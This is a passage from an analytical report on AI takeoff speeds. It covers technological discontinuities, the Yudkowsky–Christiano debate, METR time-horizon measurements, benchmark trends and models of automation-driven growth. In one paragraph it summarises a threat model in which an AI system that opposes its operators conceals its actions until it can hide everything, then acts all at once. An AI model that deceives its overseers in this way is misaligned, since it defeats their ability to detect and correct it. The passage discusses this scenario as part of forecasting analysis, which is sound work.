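Several of the jumps have a similar explanation. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. With enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes didn't have that range until 1919, and by then they were far faster than ships. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because sixteen years of steady improvement in aeroplane speed entered the record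 all at once. Grace points out that someone following the separate trends could have predicted a jump of this kind.

The *Great Eastern* was a 400-year jump if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the size of the largest British warships followed something closer to a hyperbola, with an asymptote in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. No ship could have been much earlier, because the curve goes to infinity at the asymptote, which was about that far away. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and nobody built a larger ship for some forty years.

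Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the fifteen trends where the rate changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

### Humans and other apes

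The best-known argument that intelligence is different comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power stations. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a long dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees are only somewhat cleverer than monkeys, but humans developed mathematics and spaceships.

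Humans and chimpanzees took about seven million years to diverge, a short time compared with the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. If AI research since 1955 had followed the same proportions, machines would have gone from chimpanzee level to human level in about one year. This comparison comes from Astral Codex Ten, which calls it very forced.

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at technology, so simple improvements in that direction could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and would adopt such improvements as soon as they found them. Progress in usefulness should therefore be smoother than it was in evolution.

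In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published transcript, Yudkowsky accepted that aiming for general ability would change the curve, but he thought Christiano had missed what human evolution shows about possible designs. A fairly small change to an ape's brain, selected for tasks like chipping flint, produced a mind that could also do nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concluded that some small design changes must open up a very wide range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might find one.

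This is a good argument that a jump is possible, but it doesn't establish that AI developers will start from anything like a chimpanzee. Present AI systems do valuable work in programming and mathematics but are still worse than people at other things. That is closer to Christiano's expectation that useful systems would come before fully general ones. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's reply, but it reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff and calls the arguments speculative.

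It is also unclear how much of the human advantage lies in individual brains. AI Impacts suggests it may come from groups, through inventions such as language. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) goes further and describes the gap in understanding and technology as a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. If language and accumulated culture explain most of the gap, a system that learns from human writing starts on the human side of the gap. AI systems might still make a comparable step, since they can copy skills directly from one to another.

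### One missing insight

A jump could also come from a single discovery. If general intelligence depends on one simple method, whoever finds it might go from a weak system to a very strong one. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. He also cites AlphaGo, which he says broke the trend in Go with little innovation over earlier AI, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein shapes far better than specialists had expected.

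AI Impacts answers that jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. Anyone arguing for a jump would have to show that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. If developers already have the right method and only need more computing power, progress should follow the growth in computing power, which is usually fairly smooth.

Christiano attributes the surprise of AlphaGo to how little effort had gone into Go before it. He expected fewer such surprises once companies were investing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in AI, because somebody would fill in the intermediate steps. AI companies now invest on that scale, so this is one of the more testable parts of the dispute.

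### Systems that are useful only when complete

Gradual technical progress could have a sudden effect if an almost complete system were nearly worthless. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. His more worrying example is an AI system that wants to act against its operators. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would have good reason to do nothing. A slightly better system that could hide everything might act at once, and its operators would have seen no small rebellion beforehand.

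AI Impacts offers an economic reply. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful when their bullets passed 500 metres a second. A manufacturer whose bullets reached only 100 metres a second would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to pass that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the new gun would also cost far more, so value for money would rise much less. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern to some extent, because they released enormously more energy per weight but were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up.

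People can also use incomplete systems before those systems can replace them. Drivers use computers to navigate, for example, even though computers cannot drive every car. This makes the change more gradual, but only for abilities that people can combine with their own. A human driver could not use the very quick reactions of a computer that cannot drive safely. The first machine able to do the whole job might therefore be far better than people at parts of it, such as noticing bicycles, from the first day.

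Another version of the argument is that a laboratory with one human-level system could soon run many copies of it. But those copies would mostly replace slightly worse systems that were already running in many copies. AI Impacts concludes that copying can amplify a jump but would not cause one. This seems right as long as good earlier systems exist, which the argument about incomplete systems disputes.

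### An AI that redesigns itself

Self-improvement is the other common reason to expect a jump. Christiano responds that AI systems will be mediocre at self-improvement before they are great at it, so each step will speed up research a little more than the last. Yudkowsky objects that small differences can matter enormously, as when a nuclear chain reaction dies out at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows at 1.001.

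The comparison fits the eventual outcome better than the timing, since growth starts out almost the same on either side of the feedback threshold. AI Impacts adds that self-improvement could still look like a discontinuity to people at the time if the pace rose quickly enough.

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009) that many stories in which an AI becomes superintelligent overnight are circular, because they "seem to assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point". A machine only as good as one human researcher would improve itself about as quickly as one researcher could improve it.

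Hall estimated that about 30,000 people were working on cognitive science, and assumed that together they improved it at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. One human-level AI would then add only about 0.002% improvement a year, so it would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware.

Hall then imagined that all 30,000 researchers handed their jobs to AI systems and spent their own salaries on running them. Within ten years, cheaper hardware and better software would turn the 30,000 into the equivalent of about 5 billion people, growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. This is very fast, but it would still take years, and Hall considered it an upper limit.

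Part of Hall's evidence is now out of date. He argued that if AI were especially good at programming, programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive, and in 2009 they did not. His charge of circularity doesn't depend on that evidence, but it assumes that the first human-level machine stays near human level until its own research improves it. Yudkowsky describes how that assumption could fail. Once someone has a working artificial mind, they could make it a hundred times larger with a hundred times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster, which would make it superhuman before it had redesigned anything.

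AI Impacts has a good reply to this too. If extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using as much of it as they could afford. A sudden gain would require a lot of suitable hardware that nobody had yet used in this way, perhaps because the method that made it useful was new. So the case for an overnight takeoff relies heavily on someone finding a missing insight, even when self-improvement is supposed to drive the takeoff.

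### Christiano's test

In 2018 Christiano proposed a way to tell the two views apart. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts also gives a version with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

World output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth in the world economy. It could also end within a few years, which is too short to count as slow in Bostrom's sense.

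The test measures economic output, and its result does not always show whether ability jumped. If output followed the growth equation with p = 2, it would double between eight and four years before the asymptote, and the first one-year doubling would run from two years to one year before it. This counts as slow. With p = 4, the four-year doubling would end about seven months before the asymptote, but the first one-year doubling would begin about fourteen months before it. If the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins, this smooth curve counts as a fast takeoff. The border between slow and fast is at p = 3. A real jump in ability could also count as slow if companies took many years to put it to use.

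Yudkowsky rejects output as a measure for a related reason. He expects regulations and slow institutions to keep AI from having much effect on the economy until a system is powerful enough to ignore them. In 2021 he mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that better AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but designing vaccines was no longer what delayed them.

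Neither man was certain. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of his slow pattern at 69% after the debate, down about four points from before it. Neither doubling has happened yet.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on an earlier test, because steady progress that leads to a sudden jump looks the same, until the jump, as steady progress that continues. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

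Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought that OpenAI's result did not yet meet the bet's formal terms but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Progress was certainly faster than Christiano had expected. The result is weaker evidence of a jump, because earlier systems had already come close to this level, as Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out. In May, for example, Google announced that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad.

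### The record since 2025

AI systems have made some of their steepest gains on recent tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Human test-takers averaged 60%. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses interactive environments, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, the foundation behind both tests, began publishing ARC-AGI-3 scores in March 2026.

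| Test | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3% |
| | February 2026 | 72.9%, then 84.6% |
| | September 2026 | 95% (OpenAI's figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | 62.7% |

(The ARC-AGI-3 scores are like-for-like. With supporting software that used features designed by OpenAI, the model that scored 62.7% reached 99.9% on the same day.)

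On ARC-AGI-2, the best systems went from far below the human average to well above it in nine months. If earlier systems had taken a year to get from zero to 3%, the rise to 72.9% would equal more than 23 years of progress at that pace, but such a short, slow trend at the bottom of a scale is a poor basis for extrapolation. Companies also released a series of models during those nine months, and AI Impacts counts only progress that arrives on one occasion, so this looks like a very fast climb rather than a discontinuity in the strict sense.

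Whether the latest rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came early or late depends on the assumed trend. Scores rose by about 30 points in the four months to late July, then by another 32.5 in about six weeks. The second rise was roughly three months early if the trend was linear, but late if it was exponential, because the score had been doubling about every three weeks and this doubling took about six. Neither trend has enough data to establish a robust jump, and three months is far short of the ten-year minimum AI Impacts uses.

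Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, gives a longer record. Its best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 14 or 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which puts Astra at most about two months ahead of the trend. The change of pace in 2024 is important, but it was a bend in the curve, and it came well before AI passed the human average on ARC-AGI-2. Passing that average did not cause any obvious burst in the index. (A combined index may also hide jumps in particular abilities.)

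This record modestly favours Christiano's view of the approach to human level. Yudkowsky also expected many trends to stay smooth until a system crossed some critical point, so smooth trends before that point are only weak evidence against him. The record does count against the idea that reaching the human average on a hard test is itself such a point.

The ten-year minimum is also a strange standard for a field that moves this quickly. On Epoch's index, ten years of progress at the recent pace would be about 150 points, while the gap between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra is only 41. A model that came two years early would be about 30 points above the trend. AI Impacts would not count this as even a moderate discontinuity, though the jump would be nearly three-quarters as large as the gap between GPT-4 and Astra.

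## How the choice of measure changes the shape of the curve

Whether a rise in test scores counts as gradual or sudden depends partly on the units. In chess, for example, the same results can produce a straight line, an exponential or an S-shaped curve.

Chess players compare strength by Elo rating. Ignoring draws, a 400-point lead means the stronger player's odds of winning are 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means they are 100 to 1. Ord explains that the rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Suppose a program starts 800 points below a champion whose rating never changes, and gains 100 points a year.

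| Year | Rating compared with the champion's | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 4 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 8 | equal | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line, while the odds grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. The chance of winning barely changes for four years, rises steeply over the next eight and then levels off. Someone who saw only the match results might report a breakthrough followed by a plateau.

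Ord points out that general intelligence is even harder to put on a scale than skill at chess. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide how much more intelligent each one was than the one below it, and it is unclear whether that question has a right answer.

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, which avoids part of the problem. If people agree on when the old trend would have reached a certain level, changing the units does not alter how early a new system got there. But people may extend the old trend in different ways, as with the steamship *Great Eastern*.

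### What a change of scale can hide

Taking a logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line. Logarithms can also hide super-exponential growth, since a double exponential becomes an ordinary exponential after one logarithm and a straight line after two.

Taking the logarithm of a measure does not remove a vertical asymptote. If dA/dt = A², with t in years, and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one year. The number of times A has doubled is its logarithm to base 2. One day before the asymptote, A has doubled between eight and nine times, and one second before it, just under 25 times. Growth looks far less dramatic on this scale, but the number of doublings still passes every finite level before the year is up, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. Ord concludes that the test for an asymptote gives the same answer on either scale.

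The exponent p depends more on the choice of measure. If a second laboratory measured the same progress by C = A², it would find that dC/dt = 2C^1.5 and report p = 1.5 instead of 2, with an initial growth rate of 200% a year instead of 100%. The formula for the time to the asymptote, 1/(g(p − 1)), gives one year in both cases. Estimates of p from different measures are not directly comparable, even when they imply the same date.

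A measure with a maximum can remove the asymptote. In the same example, 1 − 1/A starts at 0, rises in a straight line, and reaches its maximum of 1 at the end of the year, when A becomes infinite.

### When reliability reaches 100%

Engineers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures, which is how long a system runs, on average, before it makes a mistake. If a system performs one task an hour, fails at 10% of them, and cuts its failure rate by one percentage point every month, its success rate rises in equal steps from 90% to 100% over ten months. Its mean time between failures starts at 10 hours and reaches 20 hours after five months and 100 hours after nine. After ten months it is infinite, because the failure rate is zero.

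Ord uses mean time between failures to distinguish an infinity in a measure from one in the thing measured. Physicists make the same distinction about black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at its event horizon, the boundary that nothing can cross back over. Decades later, physicists established that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remained in any coordinates. An infinite mean time between failures is also an infinity in the measure, because it describes perfect reliability, which may be hard to achieve but is not paradoxical.

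(The infinity also depends on how the errors disappear. If the failure rate halved every month, the mean time between failures would double every month and stay finite.)

Similar care is needed with the models of a software intelligence explosion, because it is software efficiency that goes to infinity in them. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord points out that unlimited computing power might not bring success in fields without such checks, so software efficiency could become infinite while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

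### How METR estimates a time horizon

One of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon, resembles a mean time between failures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out a particular type of file from four file names, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

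Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

odds of success = (h/t)^β

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the odds are even, so h is the length of task at which the predicted success rate is 50%. If β is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the predicted success rate is 33% for a two-hour task and 9% for a ten-hour task.

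This is the chess rating formula with tasks in place of opponents. An exponential rise in the horizon corresponds to a steady rise in Elo rating, so the same progress could fairly be called linear.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a system can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

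Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, both OpenAI models. In January 2026, METR used a larger set of 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for data since 2024.

A horizon that doubles every 207 days grows about 3.4-fold a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Some of that difference comes from METR's change of tasks. With the original set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. The increase from about tenfold to about 17-fold came mostly from the new set, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, making the line through them steeper.

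### Why long horizons are unreliable

The new set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. Once a system succeeds at nearly everything in the set, very few tasks determine the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

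A March note by METR (2026) shows how the calculation can go wrong near that limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. If it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate would have dropped to 9 hours. A few failures at easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks would have reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. METR nevertheless considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

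Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they are fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the AI must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Growth in other fields looks similarly exponential, so one could be more confident about the trend than about any particular horizon.

METR released a further update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continues where a computer can check the result, but AI is weaker where the work takes judgement. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human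 Work*, Faisal (2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. Both figures are second-hand, from the news site The Information.

### Forecasts of an infinite horizon

Some forecasters expect the doublings to get shorter. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In one version of its timelines model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into ten times the length of the first, so if the first takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years.

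There are two main reasons for modelling the horizon this way. First, later doublings may require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks means learning to plan and to correct mistakes, whereas a person who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one. Second, an AI able to match people at tasks of any length would have no finite horizon. Kwa and colleagues accept that an AGI "could technically have an infinite time horizon". If such a system is built, the horizon must reach infinity by that date, which an exponential curve never does.

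The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that this assumption largely fixes the answer in advance, because the starting horizon has little effect on the date. The arithmetic supports this. If the first doubling takes six months, a one-hour horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) after about 32 months, and a one-second horizon would take only 20 months longer. Under an exponential with a constant six-month doubling time, starting at one second instead of one hour would add almost six years.

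METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The faster growth since 2024 could mean that doubling times keep getting shorter, or that growth shifted once to a steeper exponential. If the doubling time was 89 days at the end of 2025 and each later doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, doublings would have taken less than two months by November 2026. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is evidence against this, but not strong evidence, because METR changed the tasks and the figure may be an average over a longer period.

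Ramez Naam questions what the horizon means for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, and the original AI 2027 forecast was more than 100 times too long.

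Part of this gap may be a difference in units, because METR's times come from people who are new to the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. At a steady doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would also close a 33-fold gap in about a year and a half. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figures rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, progress on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to when AI can do a company's research.

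Even an infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, however long they were. People are less reliable than that, as the professionals in the original study succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute. But Ord notes that the system might still be unable to keep learning on the job, learn from a few examples or think creatively, and that another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. An infinite horizon would also do little by itself to bring about an intelligence explosion, because it measures how long the tasks are rather than how fast AI does them.

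### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities in language models that are now several generations old. Small models seemed to lack abilities such as multi-digit arithmetic entirely, and larger ones suddenly had them. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from all-or-nothing scoring.

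The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each digit could rise steadily from 50% to 70% while its score for fully correct answers stayed near zero. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic scores became smooth curves.

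Wei replied that people usually want the exact answer to a sum, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that, even with scores that allowed partial credit, some abilities stayed at the level of guessing until a model became good enough at predicting text in general, and then improved. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the apparent jumps, but probably not all. Where it does, a smooth curve on another scale helps with forecasting only if forecasters know beforehand which scale to use and what score a model must reach on it.

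METR's scoring is all-or-nothing too, but its tasks range from seconds to many hours. Systems pass different tasks at different times, so the overall horizon can rise smoothly even if progress on each task is sudden. Kwa and colleagues also tried scores with partial credit, and o3 was still above the long-run trend.

### Why the singularity can always look near

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued about twenty years ago that the approaching singularity is an illusion created by graphs. In his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, he observes that an exponential curve always seems to shoot upwards at its latest point. Extending the graph by ten years makes the old vertical stretch look almost flat, and a new one appears at the end.

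If a quantity grows exponentially, doubling every year, the last year accounts for half the height of the graph, whichever year that is. No date on the curve is special, so a steep end isn't evidence that anything is about to happen.

Kelly also discusses a chart, used by Kurzweil, on which the gaps between major events shrink as they approach the present. He says Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded the singularity was happening then. But the chart measures time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, and its straight line depends on which events are included. Franklin would have got the same line only if he had chosen events crowded together just before 1800. People may well choose events this way because recent ones seem more important, but that is a selection bias, not a property of exponential growth.

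Kelly's argument doesn't cover growth with a vertical asymptote, because the percentage growth rate rises and the date of the asymptote stays fixed as the observer approaches it. Von Foerster's population equation puts the asymptote in late 2026 whether the observer is in 1800 or 1960. The equation was wrong, but not because the date kept receding. Growth that levels off also has a fixed steepest point, which is halfway to the ceiling on a logistic curve, and a jump happens on a particular date.

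The argument applies better to growth that follows A log A, which can always seem a year away from infinity even though its growth rate keeps rising.

Exponential growth can also have sudden consequences without any special point on the curve, as in Kurzweil's example of lily pads that multiply until they cover the whole lake.

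## Why the last tasks to be automated could hold back the rest

Automation can cause a late surge even if machines take over tasks at a steady pace, because people can put more and more of their time into the tasks that remain. This differs from lily pads suddenly covering a lake, which happens because they keep doubling.

Suppose a team divides its time equally among 100 tasks, and every product needs all of them. If machines start doing 50 of the tasks instantly, the team can spend all its time on the other 50 and make products twice as fast. If machines do 90 of the tasks, output is 10 times as high, and if they do 99 it is 100 times as high. In general, if a share s of the work becomes instant and people move to the remainder, output is multiplied by

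1/(1 − s)

If machines do 90 tasks instantly, the remaining tasks still limit output to 10 times its old level, however clever the machines become. But the same formula means that most of the gain comes when the last tasks are automated. Automating the first 50 tasks adds as much output as the team used to produce, the next 40 add eight times that amount, and the next nine add 90 times that amount.

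If machines take over ten of the original tasks every year, output rises by 11% in the first year and doubles in the ninth. In the tenth year, people stop limiting output. If machines instead take over a tenth of the *remaining* tasks every year, output rises by a steady 11% a year. So whether growth speeds up depends on whether the last tasks take much longer to automate than the earlier ones.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that there are now more radiologists, and they are paid more. He attributes this to weak links, since radiologists do more than read scans and would still have tasks left over if AI read the scans.

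### How a delay can make the last step bigger

No machine is instant. The table gives total output, compared with its level before automation, for machines of different speeds.

| Share of work automated | Machines 10 times as fast as people | Machines 1,000 times as fast | Instant machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

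If machines are only ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work makes little difference. If they are a thousand times as fast, it raises output elevenfold. Until the last task is automated, machines can keep getting faster at all the others without raising output much. The longer the delay, the more output can jump when a machine takes over that task, so a hard last step can make the change more sudden.

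The rise in output from 91 to 1,000 depends on the last machine being fast too. If it does the last 1% of the work only twice as fast as people, output rises only to 167.

The gains from automating a task are likely to start small. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that when costs change smoothly, firms switch from a person to a machine just as the machine becomes equally cheap. The switch then adds nothing to productivity, and the gains come afterwards as the machine improves. Productivity would jump only if the machine were already far cheaper than a person when firms started using it. That is unusual for a tractor but more plausible for software, which might fail at a task in one version and do it at very low cost in the next.

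### When one task cannot make up for another

The formula 1/(1 − s) assumes that every product needs the tasks in fixed proportions. Economists use a more general production function:

Y = (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and αᵢ is how important that task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. At σ = 0, the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions.

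When σ is below 1, each task is a weak link. For example, if σ = 0.5 and there are two equally important tasks, with both α's set to 1, the function becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task has an output of 2, total output is 1. If the output of the first task becomes infinite, 1/Y₁ falls to zero and total output rises to 2. It can't rise further unless the output of the second task increases.

The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. In a competitive market, the share of total cost that goes to a group of tasks, s, equals that group's share of the sum in the brackets. If the group's output becomes infinite, its part of the sum vanishes and 1 − s of the sum is left. Total output is then multiplied by

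(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones's favourite example is software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP. At σ = 0.5, an infinite amount of software would add only about 2% to GDP. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would add 0.9%, and at σ = 0.75 it would add about 6%.

They also consider AI that does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. If that work accounts for a third of GDP, output rises by about 19% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5, and it more than triples at σ = 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another version, from an essay Jones published this summer, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP again rises by 19%. Those figures imply an elasticity (σ) of only 0.2.

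These figures are small partly because the formula holds the output of all the other tasks fixed. If people move to the remaining tasks, as they did in the team example, and are as productive as the people already doing those tasks, output is multiplied by a further 1/(1 − s), and the exponent becomes −1/(1−σ).

| Cost share automated | Nobody moves, σ = 0.3 | People move, σ = 0 | People move, σ = 0.3 |
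|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 720 |

For cognitive work, reassigning workers to other tasks raises the gain from 19% to 78%. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the lower figure is more realistic for the first few years and the higher one for later decades. For software, reassignment hardly matters, because the gain is only about 3% even if everyone is reassigned.

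Part of the evidence for a low σ comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their income on it. The share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to about 3%. The production function implies such a fall when σ is below 1, because the price of an abundant input then falls faster than its use grows.

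Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour across the economy, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ, because the estimates include cases where a machine takes over a whole task. In this model, a machine can completely replace a person at a task, but a low σ means that doing more of that task is a poor substitute for doing another.

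### Where the argument comes from

The idea of weak links draws heavily on the work of Michael Kremer, whose population model appeared earlier in this report. In 1993 he also published an "O-ring" theory of economic development, partly inspired by the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI able to generate ideas could in principle cause a growth singularity, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth down. Economists call a version of this Baumol's cost disease, in which the slowest-improving activities take up a growing share of an economy's spending.

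The 2017 paper left open how strong the effect would be. It took the pace of automation as given and allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti try to quantify the effect.

### Seventy years of automation in the United States

Their main data cover the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023. They also study agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. Official statistics give output, the amounts of capital and labour used, and the share of income that goes to each, but nobody records what share of tasks machines have taken over.

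To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 150 tasks that had been essential to each sector throughout the period and that people could in principle do. The tool then rated how far machines had taken over each task in different years. For private business as a whole, the average task was 33% automated in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the *remaining* tasks each year.

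The data do not show how much labour each newly automated task had used. Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, the next tasks to be automated use at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, Hans Moravec's observation that work that is hard for people is often easy for machines. Human vision and walking improved over millions of years of evolution, but there was no selection for chess, so people need a lot of labour to do many of the things machines do well. If machines first took over the tasks that used the least labour, each would free little labour and automation would explain less of past growth.

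With this assumption, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over another task, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, because the tasks left to people would have held everything else back.

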